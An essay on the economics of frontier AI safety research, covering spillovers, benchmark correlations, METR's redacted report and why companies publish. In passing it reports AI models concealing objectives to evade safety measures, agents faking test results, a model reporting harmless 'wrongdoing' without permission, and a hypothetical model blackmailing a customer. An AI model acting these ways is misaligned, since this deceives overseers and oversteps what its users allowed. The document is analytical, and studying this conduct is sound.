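Buyers will pay extra for a safer model only if they can tell which model is safer. Suppose developer A's model makes a serious mistake once in a million requests and developer B's makes one in 100,000. A company that tries each model on 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no serious mistakes from A's and a 90% chance of seeing none from B's. It would need to try B's model on about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Until then the two models look equally safe, so A can't charge more for making serious mistakes a tenth as often.

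Buyers can learn from experience how often failures of this kind happen. A bank that handles a million requests a month would see about ten serious mistakes a month from B's model and one from A's. But no buyer can judge the risk of a catastrophe by waiting to see how often one happens. Developers may find it hard to judge the danger too. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

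Reputation could make up for some of this, since every buyer would learn from a single public disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that the prospect of losing users' trust may give companies more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies, though it notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that incentives are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Reputation therefore works best for a sudden accident that everyone can link to one model, and poorly when a model helps with one step of an attack that is discovered years later.

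Even a buyer that understood the danger perfectly would have little reason to pay to reduce it. A $20 million research project that lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000 would be worth $100 million to the world. A bank that would lose $200 million in the catastrophe would gain only $2,000 on average from the project. A thousand such banks together would gain $2 million, a tenth of the project's cost.

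The developer is unlikely to collect even that. Each bank gets the same protection whether it pays A, buys from B or uses no AI at all, so it does best to let others pay. By contrast, a bank gets resistance to prompt injection only by using a model that has it. The developer also would not bear the whole loss itself. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the damage would fall on people who had no contract with anyone involved.

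### When work for buyers protects everyone

Someone who thinks the market will provide enough safety could reply that buyers needn't care about catastrophes, as long as the work they pay for also prevents them. Some methods, such as RLHF, serve both purposes. Training that stops a coding agent from faking its test results might also make a much more powerful system less likely to deceive its overseers, since in both cases the model only appears to do what it was asked.

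In Tsoy's appendix, which allows for several kinds of safety, investment depends on this overlap. Each kind needs its own investment, and the provider and its clients spend on it according to how much its failures cost the clients. A kind whose failures cost them nothing gets no investment and can improve only as a by-product of other work.

Fixing an everyday failure is more likely to reduce the risk of a catastrophic one as a by-product when both have the same cause and the developer removes it. Often the developer can sell a cheaper fix that leaves the cause in place. If an agent cheats by editing tests, the developer could train it to stop looking for such shortcuts, or it could lock the test files. Either way, the customer sees genuine test results. Only the training has much chance of making a later model more trustworthy, but if locking the files costs less, the developer has a commercial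 reason to do that instead.

Commercial and public interests in safety also diverge once a model is safe enough for its buyers. A retailer may accept that one prompt injection in 1,000 succeeds, because it can refund the few customers affected. The public would want a far lower rate if the same model could operate a power grid, but the retailer won't pay for that extra safety. This gap could narrow as companies let AI agents move large sums or run machinery, because those companies would then need much lower failure rates themselves.

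A safety method must also keep working as models improve. Buyers pay for the model they can use now, and a technique that relies on people checking that model's answers may fully satisfy them, but it may be of little use for a later system whose work people can't check.

Some precautions don't also solve an everyday problem for customers. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon doesn't help a company that wants to use the model for its accounts. A stricter filter on biology questions can make the product worse, because it also blocks legitimate work. A drug company whose scientists keep running into refusals would pay for a model with a looser filter, and a rival developer may be willing to sell it one.

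## Safety research that also speeds up capabilities

Some safety research makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner, an effect called a capability spillover. This can happen without a knowledge spillover. For example, developer A might find a method that makes its model both safer and more capable, but keep it secret so that only A's model improves. If A publishes the method, rival developer B can use it to improve its own model too.

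### How one result can do both

A model often has abilities that its users can't easily access. A model trained only to predict the next word may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Training it to do what the user wants makes it less likely to misbehave and also makes its existing abilities much more useful.

Safety research can also improve a system's results on hard problems. In 2023 OpenAI trained a reward model to grade every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. The company presented this partly as safety work, since it rewards reasoning that people have approved. When OpenAI used the reward model to choose among many attempted solutions, the chosen solution was correct for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

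Other effects are indirect. An explanation of why a model fails helps engineers see what to fix. If a safeguard makes a company willing to release a model, revenue from that model can pay for the next one. These effects are hard to measure because a product's success has many causes.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

RLHF began as a way to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what it did, and a reward model predicted their preferences for the rest. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot something new, such as a backflip. The aim was to make human oversight take little enough time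 to be practical for the most advanced systems.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models by using it to further train GPT-3 models of several sizes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Human judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

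The small model gave more useful answers than the large one but had no more knowledge. The judges compared answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, which tested usefulness rather than knowledge or reasoning. RLHF produced only part of the improvement, because InstructGPT was first trained to imitate answers that people had written. Even so, a developer could now get a more useful product by applying a safety method than by making the model a hundred times larger, and at far lower cost.

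In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in a similar way. By one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later, faster growth than any earlier consumer app. Google and Microsoft hurried to release their own chatbots.

### Christiano's defence and his critics

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021 and defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how such training might go wrong. Once it worked, they could study its failures, including answers that look good to a judge but aren't. More ambitious safety methods need the same machinery. In one of them, debate, AI systems argue against each other to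 help a person judge which answer is right.

Critics argue that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He guessed "wildly" that his own work at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

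He also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seemed. People would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt when they found out. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to dangerous ones, so he thought extra months early on were worth less than extra months later.

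One commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, the easy access and the public's surprise at how far models had come since GPT-3. Part of the disagreement was about what counted as AI investment. Christiano would accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion if the annual total was $200–500 billion. But he thought the release had brought powerful AI only one to four weeks closer, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

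The evidence they and others cited was weak. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. An outsider had guessed that it was trained without RLHF, and if so, RLHF might be what made a chatbot fit to sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself more than earlier models without RLHF had.

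Another objection is that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and otherwise they are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano's defence of early work on RLHF is reasonable, but bringing a method forward can bring its commercial effects forward too. His defence works best if safety researchers got several extra years to study RLHF while profitable chatbots arrived about when they would have anyway. He conceded that he had expected some of the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. The early start was therefore less useful for safety than he had hoped.

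### Interpretability and model design

Interpretability research could speed up AI development by showing engineers how to design better models. The best-known example begins with induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in March 2022. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

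Nine months later, a team at Stanford and the University at Buffalo used this idea to improve state-space models. These models process long texts with less computation than the transformer, the standard design for language models, but they were worse at language. The team tested them on two artificial tasks, one based on induction heads. The models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text, so the team designed a new component, H3, to do both. A small model that combined H3 with two layers of the transformer's attention mechanism predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. The team that built Mamba, a popular later design, also tested it on an induction-head task.

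Interpretability clearly contributed to this work but probably wasn't essential, because the other task exposed a similar weakness and came from older research on memory in neural networks that had nothing to do with safety. The team also built larger hybrids, but the largest had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Frontier developers publish little about how they design their models, so outsiders can't tell whether interpretability has helped with any of them. The example shows that interpretability can inform model design, but not that it has advanced frontier capabilities.

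### What safety benchmarks measure

A company can also mislabel a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen by checking whether standard safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

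The table gives some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
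| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model.

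How closely a safety score tracks capabilities can depend more on the measure than on the topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Root mean squared calibration error, which measures only calibration, had a 20.1% correlation.

These correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues classed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a benchmark for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA scores correlate with capability (77.7%) because the questions are hard. A researcher who uses the questions to study whether people can catch a model's mistakes is measuring something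 other than capability. The negative correlation for WMDP is also nearly automatic, because WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse.

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that training larger models alone won't solve. This also fits the economic argument, because developers already have commercial reasons to train more capable models and will solve the other problems by doing so.

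Later studies have mostly found weaker links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose dangerous tools in simulated tasks, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45 for the original 21 models and −0.16 after 19 newer ones were added, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true figure might not have changed. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) was 0.34. Among models from the same company, both correlations averaged near zero.

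These results are consistent with the 2024 study, which also found that tests of behaviour were less tied to capability than tests of knowledge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used that study's data to select benchmarks that did not track capability, and found that most of them measured different things, although three jailbreak tests largely agreed. But according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), some recent work no longer treats a bare refusal as the ideal response and also gives credit for helpfulness, such as explaining why the model can't do what the user asks. More capable models will probably be better at this, which could tie safety scores to capability again.

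### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Even research that only measures a risk can contain information that would help competitors. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Governments and the public have good reason to want this information, since AI that improves AI could leave them little time to prepare.

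METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

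Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A competitor could use such details to decide which research to try first and which problems to expect.

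The redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge Anthropic's account of the risk. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Some safety assessments don't have this problem. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Rivals probably learn less about how to build a better model from evidence about whether a company can control its agents than from evidence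 about the pace of its research.

A British House of Commons committee has challenged the redactions. It asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning for withholding the information reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

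A company could have made the same redactions because it feared a faster race, because it only wanted to protect its lead, or for some other reason. A confidential copy could help meet the public's need for scrutiny while raising the first two concerns less than publication would, because few competitors would be likely to see it.

### A test for publication

When a result makes AI both safer and more powerful, its developer can compare the two effects of publishing it. Let s be the number of percentage points by which publication reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and t the number of months by which it brings the frontier forward. Let m be the value of a month of preparation, also in percentage points of risk, since researchers and governments could use the month to make a catastrophe less likely. The net reduction in risk is then

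s − mt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result cuts the risk by 0.2 points but brings the frontier forward by one month, and that each month of lost preparation raises the risk by 0.1 points. Publishing then lowers the risk by 0.1 points overall, so A should publish. If the result brings the frontier forward by three months, the lost preparation adds 0.3 points and publishing raises the risk by 0.1 points overall. The two effects cancel out at two months.

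Both effects are relative to what would happen if A kept the result private. If B would discover the method on its own six months later, publication gives B's users only six months of extra safety. The acceleration may also be temporary. Christiano's argument about later catching up implies that a frontier three months ahead today might be only one month ahead by the time systems become dangerous, which would turn the loss of 0.1 points into a gain of 0.1.

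The debate over ChatGPT shows how much the result depends on t. With m still at 0.1, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies a harm of about 0.02 to 0.09 points, and the commenter's 8 to 16 weeks implies 0.18 to 0.37. Nobody has measured the safety benefit of RLHF, but if it were 0.2 points, the work would look clearly worthwhile on the first estimate and between neutral and harmful on the second. Both estimates cover the whole ChatGPT release, so the part due to RLHF would be smaller.

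A developer can also publish part of a result. In the three-month case, suppose A describes how to detect a dangerous behaviour but leaves out the training recipe. If that preserves 0.15 points of the benefit and brings the frontier forward by only half a month, publishing produces a gain of 0.1 points instead of a loss of 0.1. METR's report on Anthropic was a compromise of this kind, although the details it left out were evidence for its conclusions and not just a recipe.

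The test treats every month as equally valuable and doesn't account for who gets ahead. A method that "could accelerate other AI developers" may help slower ones catch up, so that more companies can build the most powerful systems, without changing when the first such system arrives. Helping rivals brings that date forward only if one of them overtakes the leader, or if the leader speeds up to stay ahead.

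### More research but less sharing

Safety research that also improves capabilities is more profitable for the developer that does it, because customers pay for better models. Publishing it also does more harm to that developer's competitive position, because rivals can use it to improve their own models. The four-developer model can include both effects.

Suppose that A and the other three developers each choose whether to publish their research. All values here are hypothetical. If A publishes, the spillover rate β is 0.8, and if it doesn't, some knowledge still leaks and β is 0.2. Publishing also earns A 0.5 per unit of research, because it attracts good researchers and improves A's reputation. Without a capability gain, v (what A earns from a unit of its own safety) is 1 and r (what it loses when rivals improve by a unit) is 0.6, as before. Now suppose that each unit of safety also brings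 a capability gain that adds 1 to both v and r.

| | No capability gain | With a capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return per unit if A publishes | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| Return per unit if A withholds | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| A's choice | Publish | Withhold |
| Research by each developer | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| Safety of each developer's model | 3.47 | 2.69 |

The capability gain leads each developer to do about 65% more research, but every model ends up less safe because the developers stop sharing. If they had to publish, each would do 1.22 units of research, and its model's safety would rise to 4.15. Each model would also become more capable, so whether the public would be better off depends on the publication test.

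Developers have the most to gain from safety research that also improves their products, so they have more reason to do it than to develop, for example, a test for dangerous biological knowledge. They also have more to lose by publishing it. The safety research that companies publish may therefore not be representative of the safety research they do.

If the leading developer keeps a safety method secret, the method can still speed up capabilities by helping that developer build its next model sooner. Meanwhile, users of all other developers' models go without the added safety.

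## Why companies publish safety research

Despite these reasons for secrecy, frontier developers publish a good deal of safety research, including methods that rivals later used. In the last example, publishing raised the spillover rate β from 0.2 to 0.8. With r at 0.6, developer A loses an extra 0.36 in business for each unit of research, so publishing is worthwhile only if its other benefits exceed that loss. For research that also improves capabilities, r was 1.6 and the extra loss was 0.96.

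Publishing could make up for the loss by helping a company hire, improving its reputation, influencing regulation or attracting free help. A company might also accept the loss for the sake of its mission. Companies with different motives would publish different things, so what a company releases is some evidence of why it publishes.

### Hiring people who want to publish

Scientists get credit for what they publish, and that credit helps them find their next job, so an employer that forbids publication may have to pay more. This trade-off is hard to see in ordinary wage data because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) therefore compared the offers that each person received, using a sample of postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several offers. Firms that let their scientists publish paid 25%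 less on average. The difference remained when Stern left out academic jobs, but it appeared only in comparisons between offers to the same person.

A firm may also allow publication even if its scientists don't value it, because taking part in open science lets the firm hear about discoveries earlier. Stern calls this a "ticket of admission". It would make the firm's researchers more productive and could raise their pay, so the 25% pay difference is what remains after any such effect. *The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, builds on Stern's work and describes the same trade-off from the scientist's side, as a choice between publishing and higher pay.

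Suppose A employs 100 safety researchers, each of whom would want $1 million a year if they could not publish. A 25% discount would save the company $25 million a year, so publishing would be worthwhile if it cost less than that in lost business. The true saving could be very different, because Stern's biologists were not choosing between companies whose shares might make them rich, and there seems to be no similar study of AI researchers.

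If recruiting were the main motive, companies would publish papers with named authors on subjects that other scientists admire. They would have little reason to treat safety research differently from capabilities research, since capabilities researchers want credit too. But safety researchers may care more about publishing, because a safety method kept inside one company protects only that company's users.

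A dispute at OpenAI provides some evidence for this. A week after the company fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from safety and alignment jobs, they wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that the freedom to disagree openly and consult outside experts was part of what had made OpenAI special, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to use that freedom. This is only their side of the dispute, but it suggests that a company that becomes less open may also become less attractive to safety researchers.

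### Reputation with buyers and officials

Buyers usually cannot tell from their own experience which model is less likely to make a rare but serious mistake. Good published research gives them other evidence, and it can persuade officials that a company understands the subject. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, for example, describes a group that turns technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

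A company can improve its reputation without revealing much about its methods. It can announce that a safeguard stopped nearly every attack but describe the safeguard only in outline. It also has a reason to choose tests on which its own models do well.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model tests another and a third scores the conversation. Anthropic tried it on 14 frontier models, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The company called the evaluation "very provisional" and warned that Sonnet 4.5's responses often included speculation about whether it was being tested, which made comparisons harder.

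The same release included less flattering results. Anthropic gave models jobs in fictional organisations and let them find evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models compared for trying to report the wrongdoing without permission, which Anthropic considers generally inappropriate for current AI systems. Some models did so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A company that cared only about looking good would probably have left these results out, although admitting faults can also earn trust.

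### Standards that rivals must meet

A developer that publishes a safety test may hope that regulators will require it. Suppose developer A already runs the test and would spend an extra $1 million to comply with a legal requirement, while its rival B would have to spend $10 million to set the test up. The requirement would improve A's competitive position even though A gave the test away. It would also stop B from saving money by skipping the test.

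In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents. OpenAI has published its own framework for managing such risks since 2023, so it already did part of what these laws require.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how fast AI companies can advance. It would also require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

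OpenAI may have had a similar motive when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, writes that these figures are among the most closely guarded at frontier developers. Zarkesh sees the disclosure as an act of good faith and a step towards a shared way of controlling the pace of AI, but adds that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to suit it better than its competitors.

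A company with this motive would publish tests, definitions and thresholds early, in enough detail for others to use them. It would have less need to publish training methods, because a regulator can require a result without saying how to achieve it. The resulting rules might still be good for the public, but they could cover only the risks that the company already handles well.

### Free help from outsiders

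People who use a free tool also find its faults, and some fix them. Anthropic released Petri expecting users to refine its measurements or build better ones, and argued that no single organisation could check every way an AI system might fail.

A Petri user describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant discovering a plan to shut it down. An auditor model then plays the target model's user, invents software tools and their results, and changes its approach as the target responds. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults, so researchers know which to read first. The first release came with 111 situations.

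Anthropic also benefited from other people's free software. The Decoder reported that it built Petri on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI in turn used an early version of Petri to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and made it harder for models to detect that they were being tested.

The third version of Petri can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. It also works with Bloom, another free Anthropic tool, which examines a single behaviour in more depth. With that version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others in the industry would see the results as neutral. Rivals have little reason to accept a ranking from a competitor whose own model came first. By then AISI had made Petri a major part of its tests of whether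 models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic had used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also released free safety tools in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that read a content policy written by the user and decide whether a message breaks it. Google's Gemma Scope 2 is a set of interpretability dictionaries and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Meta's LlamaFirewall protects AI agents by checking for prompt injection, signs that an agent has abandoned its task, and insecure code.

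| Release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri (Anthropic) | Code and test situations that work with any model | Claude and the details of its training | AISI and research fellows |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Two models to run and adapt | Training data and the version OpenAI uses itself | Discord and other companies that tested it |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Dictionaries for Gemma 3 models of every size | Equivalent tools for its commercial Gemini models | Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features |
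| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Code and small detection models | Training data for the detection models | Meta itself |

These tools help people test, study or guard a model. They don't show how to train a frontier model to behave well, so their makers lose little competitive advantage by releasing them. Google's choice of Gemma, for example, lets outsiders discover a great deal about that model without learning much about Gemini, and Google can use what they discover. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released software for tracing how a model reaches an answer. The software worked at first on small open models from Google and Meta, while Claude stayed closed.

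It is less clear how much help the companies got in return. AISI's tests benefit Anthropic, but there is no public count of the faults that outsiders found or fixed in any of these tools. There is also little evidence that frontier developers rely on one another's tools, although Anthropic adapted its auditing agents for a joint exercise with OpenAI.

### Blame that falls on the whole industry

A contributor to an online discussion about AI safety gave an economic reason for companies to share safety research but not capability research. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic can't easily show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare. The customer may then avoid AI altogether.

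The contributor also argued that customers can recover from a lack of capability more easily than from a lack of safety. A customer who gets a useless answer from one model can try another, but nobody can do that after a catastrophe that kills everyone. On this view, every company loses when one of them has a serious accident, so each has a reason to share its safety methods. But each would still do too little research, because most of the benefit would go to its competitors. The contributor would not have been surprised to find the prediction completely wrong.

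The four-developer model gives a similar result when r is negative and A gains from safer rivals. With r at −0.2 and no benefit from hiring or reputation, a unit of research earns A 1.16 if it publishes and 1.04 if it doesn't, so A publishes. Each developer then does 1.16 units. The four together would earn most if each did 4.08, and the best amount for society is 6.8.

Someone replied that the main use of safety research was to stop models from wrongly refusing requests. To an ordinary customer, a model that won't do something is no better than one that can't. A competitor can easily show one model refusing a request that another fulfils, and the customer then switches suppliers rather than losing faith in AI. If so, r is positive and companies should keep the research to themselves. Another participant thought this description of safety research was about a year out of date.

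Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. If so, companies would share research on blackmail and sabotage but keep their methods for reducing wrong refusals private. They don't always follow this pattern. OpenAI, for example, published deliberative alignment, which reduced wrong refusals as well as harmful answers.

The argument also assumes that customers and officials can't tell companies apart after an accident, but sometimes they can. In October 2023 a driverless car from the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, while its competitor Waymo kept operating and later expanded. Waymo could point to its own driving record, but a safety record is harder to build for dangers that have never occurred. Blame is probably most likely to spread after an unprecedented disaster, when no company can prove that its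 models would have behaved differently.

A company that feared such a disaster would want its least careful rivals to use its methods. It would publish complete instructions and perhaps help those rivals follow them, because inexperienced developers often need more than a paper. The four tools in the table provide only part of this support.

### Commitment to the mission

Some companies may publish because they think it is right. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to make its findings public and royalty-free. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was "committed to providing public goods", which at the time included publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing later, but to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. It also promised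 to promote wide adoption of AGI safety research.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's work into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at any task, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. "Alignment capabilities" are methods for training models to behave better, such as Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" is research on whether those methods work and on what happens inside models. Anthropic said it had regularly released safety research to benefit the field. It also hoped that useful alignment methods would encourage other developers to invest more in safety.

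A company that wanted only to make money might follow much the same policy, since keeping capabilities research secret also protects its lead. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by publishing safety research when doing so clearly hurt its business. Anthropic's publication of Constitutional AI in December 2022 seems a weak example. The method was commercially useful, but Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until the following March, so it had few customers to lose.

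Publishing has become more expensive as both companies have grown, and their stated principles have changed. OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, which The Fletcher School's article calls significant. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promises that OpenAI will work with other companies on new risks and says he expects it to cooperate with other AGI projects on serious safety problems. He also says it will be open about when, how and why its principles change. Unlike the Charter, the principles contain no promise to publish or share safety research.

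Anthropic's main change has been in its attitude to the frontier. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh still thinks that Anthropic's leaders and staff are sincere, and credits the company with valuable alignment research and real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run. This assessment is useful evidence of their sincerity because Zarkesh is a critic of the company.

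### The "race to the top"

Anthropic goes further and claims that a responsible company can lead its rivals to act more responsibly too. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes several ways it could work. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. Detailed public accounts of risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

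Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism differs from a knowledge spillover because it raises v, what rivals earn from being safe. Suppose β is 0.5 and A's example raises v from 1 to 1.2 for the other three developers. Each of them then does 0.9 units of research instead of 0.7, and its safety rises from 1.75 to 2.15. A's safety rises to 2.05 because it learns from the extra research. A loses some customers to its safer rivals but is still 0.06 better off.

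Outsiders can't check Amodei's account of the hiring conversations, and interest in a practice doesn't always lead to adoption. Google and DeepSeek have both reported using versions of Constitutional AI, which is firmer evidence that rivals adopt published methods. The timing of company policies is also suggestive. In September 2023, Anthropic published a framework that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May.

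But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic's example may have shown the others what a framework could look like, but it is hard to tell how much they would have done without it. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

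Early critics doubted that rivals would respond at all. In *Anthropic*, notes on *Core views on AI safety*, Matuschak complained that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives or explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's account of hiring partly answers this complaint. It applies best to practices that job candidates can see and admire, and less well to dull but important improvements deep inside a training process.

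Companies can also follow one another in weakening safety commitments. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions, a change Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure. Any rivals that copy Anthropic's precautions may also feel free to drop them when Anthropic does.

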